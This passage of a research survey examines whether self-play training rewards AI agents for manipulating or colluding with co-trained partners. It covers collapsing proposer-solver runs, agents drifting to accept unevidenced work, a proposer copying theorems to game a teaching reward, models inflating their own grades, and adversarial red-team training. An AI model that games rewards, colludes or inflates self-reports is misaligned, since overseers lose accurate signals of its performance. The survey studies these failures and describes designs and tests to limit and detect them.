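Solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer was scored against Python's real output than when it was scored against its own claimed output. Pu and colleagues think that scoring against real output leads the proposer to write cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers can agree more easily. The faster collapse could look like manipulation, because the proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy and so rose as that accuracy fell, but their explanation doesn't require the proposer to benefit from the collapse. In a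 simpler programming language without ambiguous outputs, the solver ended at 38% accuracy with the proposer scored against real output and at 18% with the other proposer, so scoring against real output didn't always do more damage.

### When both roles gain

Collusion, unlike manipulation, raises both agents' rewards in a way the designer didn't intend. The sum of the two roles' rewards shows how much room there is for collusion.

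In SPIRAL's games the rewards always add up to 0, so the two players can't both gain. In Absolute Zero, leaving aside the format penalties, a task with a success rate s strictly between 0 and 1 gives the proposer 1 − s and the solver an average of s. These rewards add up to 1, and no other task gives a higher total. The proposer can gain from a weaker solver, but by no more than the solver loses.

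Pu and colleagues' collapsed runs were different. A solver whose answers all agree earns 1, and a proposer scored against Python's output also earns nearly 1 if all those answers are wrong. Their combined reward is then close to 2, even though the model can no longer do the task. The two roles don't need to coordinate for this to happen, because each follows its own reward and neither reward requires the solver to be right.

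Language-model agents can also collude without any weight updates. *PROVE* (2026) studies a setting in which an agent is supposed to accept another's work only if there is evidence for it. The underlying model gets 86% to 87% of its tasks right, so feedback based on outcomes usually favours an agent that accepts everything over one that insists on evidence. Agents that learn from this feedback within a conversation drift towards accepting work without evidence. A penalty for harmful mistakes can reverse the incentive, but its right size depends on how often the work is correct, which varies between tasks and changes during training.

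### Paying a proposer for what the solver learns

Some newer designs do reward a proposer for its effect on the solver. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOAR, in which a teacher writes problems and a student trains on them. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on a separate set of hard problems. This is opponent shaping meant to help the other learner. The reward gives the teacher no incentive to weaken the student, but the same procedure would train it to do so if a designer reversed the reward's sign.

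Training a student to score each group of problems is expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates a problem's effect from gradients instead. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on some reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task reduces the loss on the reference problems by about

η · (g · g_ref)

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is highest for tasks that would move the solver's weights in the direction that helps with the reference problems. Like LOLA, the method calculates how an action would change another learner's next step.

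With a 7-billion-parameter coding model in both roles, *CompassPlay* beat Absolute Zero's reward by an average of 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, over three runs each. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0% on mathematics, slightly above the 47.7% average for Absolute Zero's reward. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty seems to have added nothing on mathematics, though it helped on coding.

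A proposer can also game a reward for teaching. In a theorem-proving experiment with separate networks, the reference was the solver's proof of a theorem that the proposer could see in its prompt. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible theorems the proposer wrote were close copies of that theorem, and many differed only in their names. Copies produce gradients that point in the right direction, but they teach the solver little new. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

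*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses a conventional solver program to check the proposer's answers to mathematical optimisation problems, and bases the reward on both this check and the problem's structure. This worked better than a reward based on the solve rate. But the designers judge structure partly by which problems the model being trained finds moderately difficult, so the reward still depends on that model's ability.

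### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also train a model to resist harmful requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that uses one network as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request it is given, disguising it if it is harmful or making it look suspicious if it is harmless. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate trained classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.

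If harm and refusal each count for 1 point, the defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful request and loses 2 for giving harmful help. It earns 2 for answering a harmless request and 0 for refusing one. Without harmless requests, the defender could get the top score by refusing everything. The attacker gets the opposite score, so it does better when the defender helps with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. The attacker earns a separate bonus for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless.

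Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe at an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. The proof uses a simpler score, from −1 to 1, that gives 0 for a refusal. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. No prompt can lead to a negative score, because the attacker would then send only that prompt and push the average below 0.

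"Safe" here means safe according to the judge, and nothing guarantees that training a language model will reach an equilibrium. The judge is a learned model, but it doesn't learn from these games. Either role can exploit its existing blind spots, much as the Go adversaries exploited KataGo's. A defender might learn to give harmful help in a form that the judge misses. The defender would then be beating a frozen opponent rather than influencing what an opponent learns.

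An attacker with its own network could benefit from teaching the defender to refuse too much or too little. In Self-RedTeam, however, the roles share weights. Each exchange of one prompt and one reply also has its own reward, so the attacker gets no reward for a failed attack that makes the next one easier.

The results suggest that training against a learning defender helps. Attackers trained against a frozen defender settled on a few patterns, such as requests about disinformation campaigns, while self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied in meaning. On 14 safety benchmarks, self-play reduced the success of attacks on models that had already had safety training, by 95% in the best case. The tests include attacks from outside the training game, so the defender must have learned more than how to handle one weak attacker.

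### A model that grades itself

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news articles. In one condition, an outside measure set the reward. In another, the model also graded its answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

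A model that always gives itself full marks earns a reward of 1 per answer, regardless of the answer's quality. If honest grading earns at most 0.6 per answer, full marks earn at least 0.4 more. In the experiment, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure instead, its accuracy was about 0.20.

Some of this inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by 0.55 when it didn't. Tying the reward to the grade therefore added about 0.37. The gap was smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task while also inflating its grades.

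This is a very simple form of reward tampering, because the model can just write down a high number without misleading a judge or teaching it anything. The experiment covers two fairly small models and 500 rounds of training, so larger models might behave differently. The results show that models will exploit an easy way to control their reward, but not that they would find the harder method of changing another model's judgement.

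### Judges that learn

That harder route exists when a judge trains alongside the model it grades. Self-rewarding language models come close to this. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes them as judging their own answers and training on the resulting preferences, so the training that changes how a model writes can also change how it judges. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A writer's answers could teach such a judge to overlook flaws, as with the writer and critic in recursive reward modelling, but training would favour this only if it rewarded those answers for the grades the writer received later.

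No one seems to have published a test of whether a language model in one of these roles learns to manipulate a partner that trains with it. R-Zero's comparison of Solvers and questions comes closest, but it covers only three rounds, and R-Zero doesn't reward the Challenger for changing the Solver. The other experiments measure accuracy, the quality of tasks or the success of attacks. They don't test whether a proposer, attacker or writer would have behaved differently if its partner had learned only from other data.

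## Training designs that limit or expose manipulation

The argument that self-play can reward manipulation depends on four premises: that the agent's reward depends on the opponent, that the agent's games influence the opponent, that some of this influence raises the agent's reward without better play, and that training credits the agent for the gain. A designer can remove the incentive by making any one of them false. Context swapping, for example, targets the last premise by moving agents between copies of the environment. Opponents that learn with no swap regret would limit how much an agent could gain by steering them, but nobody can guarantee low swap regret for a deep network.

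Most other designs change which opponents the agent meets. Their inventors wanted stronger or more robust players and weren't testing for manipulation, so the evidence that these designs prevent it is indirect.

### Pools of past selves

A frozen opponent doesn't learn, so the agent can't influence its training. But an agent that meets only one frozen opponent may learn little besides how to exploit that opponent's mistakes. For example, a Go adversary trained against a frozen KataGo beat it but lost to beginners. Designers therefore keep adding newer versions of the opponent, and each addition restores some of the agent's influence over what its opponents learn.

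When an agent trains against a pool of its past selves, its own earlier games shape every opponent it meets. Suppose the agent picks up a bad habit, loses 10 games it would otherwise have won, and drops the habit just after the designer saves a copy. The agent then wins an extra half a game on average each time it meets that copy, so it makes up its losses after 20 meetings. If it draws opponents at random from 20 versions, that takes about 400 games, compared with 20 against a single live opponent. The pool reduces the agent's influence over its opponents and delays any gain from manipulating them. But a frozen copy never unlearns the habit, as a live opponent that kept losing would tend to, so the agent can exploit it for as long as the copy stays in the pool.

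### Averaging over past play

Fictitious self-play trains each new policy against a mixture of past policies. In a two-player zero-sum game, this mixture converges to an equilibrium if the new policies are good enough replies to it. An opponent facing an equilibrium strategy cannot average more than the value of the game, so the third premise fails in this case. However, the guarantee applies to the mixture, not the newest policy, and deep networks may not find good enough replies.

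Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

1. Start with one random policy for each player.
2. Freeze all existing policies, and train a new policy for each player against a mixture of the other player's policies.
3. Add the new policies to the collection, and play every untested pairing to estimate its average result.
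4. Use the table of results to choose the next mixture, and return to step 2.

Fictitious play gives all past policies equal weight in the mixture. The double oracle algorithm instead weights them according to an equilibrium of the table.

PSRO does more than a pool to keep an agent from being rewarded for influencing how its opponents learn. Each policy finishes training before any opponent starts to respond to it. Whatever the opponent then learns can benefit only later policies, which start from scratch, so no update reinforces the earlier policy for the gain. However, each new policy has to relearn the basics, and the payoff table grows quickly, since K policies for each of n players require Kⁿ entries. A faster version trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, but this weakens the protection because opponents on the same level can learn at the same time.

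The team tested the parallel version in laser tag, where two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. They trained pairs of ordinary learners in several separate runs, then swapped partners between runs. On one small map, pairs that had trained together scored a combined 30.44 points, while swapped pairs scored 20.03, a loss of 34%. On another map the loss was 72%. With ten levels of PSRO-style training, the losses fell to 5.5% and 15%. Swapping partners caused almost no loss in an apple-gathering game, where players don't need to coordinate.

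These losses measure how much a policy depends on the partner it trained with, but they don't show that either player steered the other. The averaging seems to help. Using only the highest-level policy instead of the mixture raised the loss from 5.5% to 14.7% on the first map and from 8.2% to 27% on a third, although it slightly reduced the loss on the map with the 72% loss.

Averaging may also make an agent less able to exploit weak opponents. In a small poker game, neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its past play, ended up less exploitable than PSRO, but PSRO won more against fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues think PSRO's policies were better at recognising opponents' flaws and adapting to them during play.

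### More opponents

Training in a large population, as in Capture the Flag, can weaken the second and third premises because each agent's influence is spread across many opponents and the benefit of weakening one opponent is shared among many agents. How much this helps depends on which agents play each other.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained one main agent, the protagonist, against n opponents that played only the protagonist. A larger n gave each opponent a smaller share of the protagonist's games, but it did not reduce the protagonist's influence on any opponent, because each opponent still learned only from games against the protagonist. The procedure alternated between training the protagonist against frozen opponents and training the opponents against a frozen protagonist, which limited live influence because the two sides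 never learned at the same time.

The experiment measured exploitability, not manipulation. The team trained protagonists for 25 million steps, froze them, and then trained new adversaries against them for up to 50 million steps. In a zero-sum version of laser tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform an agent trained by ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform a protagonist trained with 80 opponents.

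However, with continued training, adversaries eventually beat the population-trained agents on average but got worse against the self-play agents. By that measure, ordinary self-play was more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training was less stable against self-play agents. The robustness of self-play agents also varied widely from run to run.

The second game was Simple Push, in which a defender knows which of two landmarks is the target and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. Adversaries could exploit self-play agents in this game only after the team added a message channel that had no effect on the rules. Training the aggressor against two opponents made it much more robust, but using 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further benefit.

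Every opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist, so training with n opponents took n + 1 times as much computation as self-play, or three times as much with two opponents and 81 times as much with 80. The benefit probably depends more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on how many positions it has, but two simple games are too few to establish this.

### AlphaStar's league

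StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players build armies in real time and try to destroy each other's buildings. Strategies can beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious self-play wasn't enough to produce strong agents.

The solution was a league in which some agents train to expose the others' flaws instead of beating everyone. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds of agent, all of which began by imitating human games:

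- The three **main agents**, one for each race, played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents they could no longer beat.
- The three **main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. If they won too rarely to learn much, they practised against earlier versions.
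- The six **league exploiters** looked for strategies that no frozen player in the league could beat.

Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, a frozen copy of it joined the league. The exploiter then restarted training from its original imitation weights. League exploiters followed a similar rule but restarted only a quarter of the time.

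The league didn't draw frozen opponents uniformly. An agent A usually met a frozen player B with probability proportional to

(1 − P[A beats B])ᵖ

where a larger p puts more weight on hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and an agent wins half its games against 19 frozen players and 90% against a twentieth. It would meet the twentieth in 5% of games under a uniform draw, but in only 0.2% under this rule. An agent that has weakened an opponent therefore soon stops meeting it. It could in principle lose to that opponent on purpose to meet it more often, but AlphaStar's reward for winning covers only the current game.

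The exploiters have little chance to gain by teaching the main agents bad habits, because the main agents train against frozen copies of the exploiters rather than the live ones, and a main exploiter loses everything it has learned after each copy is made. The main agents have more influence on each other. Main agents for different races are separate networks, and 35% of games are between their latest versions, so the second premise is partly true for them. Their main protection is that training credits each game separately.

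A smaller experiment, with one map and one race, shows what exploiters added:

| Agents in the league | Main agent's Elo rating | Score of the whole league |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

By the usual Elo formula, the gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the weaker version. A higher league score means the league is harder to exploit, but the score also counts the exploiters' own strategies, so it doesn't measure how hard the main agent alone is to exploit.

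In another comparison, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, but on average over training it won only 46% of games against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat. Fictitious self-play had a 69% win rate on the same measure, but a rating of only 1,143. An equal mix of self-play and prioritised past opponents had the highest win rate, 71%, and the highest rating, 1,540.

The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. The final agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. They also improved against test agents that imitated particular human strategies and were not used in training. An agent that had only learned to beat weakened partners should have failed both tests. But AlphaStar played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how well it would resist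 someone who played it repeatedly to find a weakness. KataGo lost to new adversaries even after nine rounds of attack and defence, so an agent that beats every exploiter in its league may still have flaws.

Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents were exploiters, and each agent used the same amount of hardware, so exploiters used three quarters of the total. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that a single training period for exploiters would have taken more than 10 days in its setup with AlphaStar's number of steps. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also names the extra computation as the design's drawback.

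### Adversaries that don't wreck the game

In a cooperative game, an agent that finds its partner's weakness has no reason to exploit it, because both would lose reward. But an adversary rewarded for lowering its partner's score may simply ruin the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* calls this self-sabotage.

For example, suppose the first player chooses A or B, and the second chooses C, D or E. Each player earns 1 if they choose A and C or B and D, 0 if they choose A and D or B and C, and −1 whenever the second player chooses E. An adversary in the second role always chooses E. The first player then earns −1 whether it chooses A or B, so it learns nothing.

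Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) requires an adversary's policy to be a best reply to at least one possible partner. E is never a best reply, so RPG rules it out. Against a player who always chooses A, the adversary's most harmful remaining choice is D, the best reply to B. The first player can respond by choosing B more often. At equilibrium, it chooses A and B equally often and earns at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

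RPG enforces this requirement through opponent shaping. Each adversary trains in a separate copy of the game with another network, the manipulator, and learns to maximise its own reward there. The manipulator is trained to make the adversary perform badly with the partner under attack. Like LOLA, it calculates how its play will change the adversary's next learning step. The adversary therefore learns a strategy that makes sense with some partner but fails with the one under attack. The manipulators are discarded after training.

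The effect was clear in Overcooked, a game about preparing meals together. An earlier method trained two policies to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. They scored 240 with copies and 1.25 with each other, but the low score came only from blocking the plate dispenser. Policies trained with RPG scored 240 in both cases. In the same layout, an RPG adversary cut a self-play policy's score to 4.6. The self-play policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the adversary moved anticlockwise.

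In a coin-collecting game, one kind of RPG attack reduced a self-play policy's average reward from 0.98 to 0.16. A policy trained with RPG for robustness earned 0.93 in training and 0.84 under the same attack. A different RPG attack only reduced the self-play policy's reward to 0.96, so doing well under one attack doesn't show that a policy is robust.

RPG made one training method about three times slower, and its noisy gradient estimates required large batches. It also has not been proven to produce rational agents. In a zero-sum game, hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself, so RPG's rationality requirement changes nothing for Go.

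Each adversary also practises a little with its real partners, usually with a weight of 5% to 20%, so that they aren't completely unfamiliar. The team found that too much of this practice removed the manipulator's influence entirely, though they don't report how much is too much. This suggests that a learner with enough other partners is hard to manipulate, which supports using varied training partners as a defence.

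### Telling skill from a changed opponent

A designer can also test for manipulation after training. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against its co-trained opponent but only 52% against outsiders, which are similar agents from separate training runs. The agent is then about as strong as the outsiders, and its 90% needs another explanation. The designer should next play the opponent against the same outsiders. All the figures in this example are invented:

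| Match | Opponent weak in general | Weakness specific to the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's wins against its co-trained opponent | 90% | 90% |
| Agent's wins against outsiders | 52% | 52% |
| Opponent's wins against outsiders | 11% | 49% |
| Agent's wins against the opponent, as predicted from the outsider games | 90% | 53% |

Multiplying the odds gives the prediction, as in Elo ratings. In the first case, 52:48 times 89:11 is about 8.8 to 1, or 90%. The opponent's general weakness explains the agent's whole advantage. In the second case, the opponent is about as strong as the outsiders, so the agent must be using a weakness that the outsiders don't exploit.

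The designer still needs to find out why the opponent is weak. An opponent that loses to everyone may have become worse during training or may never have been good. The designer can tell which by testing saved versions from earlier in training. If an earlier version won 50% of its games against the outsiders and the final one wins 11%, the opponent got worse. To check whether the agent caused this, the designer can train another copy of the opponent with a partner that has no incentive to steer it.

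A weakness that only the agent can exploit could also be one it taught the opponent. To check, the designer can play the finished agent against versions of the opponent saved before the two trained together. If the agent wins 90% of those games too, the weakness was probably there already, but if it wins 55%, the opponent probably acquired most of the weakness later. These comparisons need many games, since a true win rate of 52% could easily produce anything from 42% to 62% in a sample of 100.

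Another approach is to stop the opponent from learning and watch whether the agent's behaviour changes, as Khan and colleagues did with Shaper in the prisoner's dilemma. Shaper moved towards defecting against opponents whose learning stopped while they were defecting, and exploited those whose learning stopped while they were cooperating. Good Shepherd, which has no memory of earlier episodes, failed to adapt. If a Go agent stopped losing ladders on purpose once its opponent could no longer learn, it had probably been losing them to teach the opponent. A policy without memory of earlier games would need more training before its behaviour could change.

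Khan and colleagues also recommend checking that a beginner can still learn against an experienced but ordinary agent. Without this check, a lopsided score is weak evidence of shaping.

The choice of outsiders can change the result of a cross-play test. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, Good Shepherd earned 16.16 against naive learners, 20.23 against Shaper and nothing against a copy of itself. Outsiders trained by the same method may also share a weakness, as several Go programs did with cyclic attacks, and so miss a bad habit that the agent taught its training partner. An agent that recognises that partner could also pass the test by playing normally against everyone else.

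Freezing an opponent's weights also doesn't stop it from adapting within a game, as the sequence models that were extorted did. To test such an opponent, a designer would have to clear its memory of earlier rounds as well.
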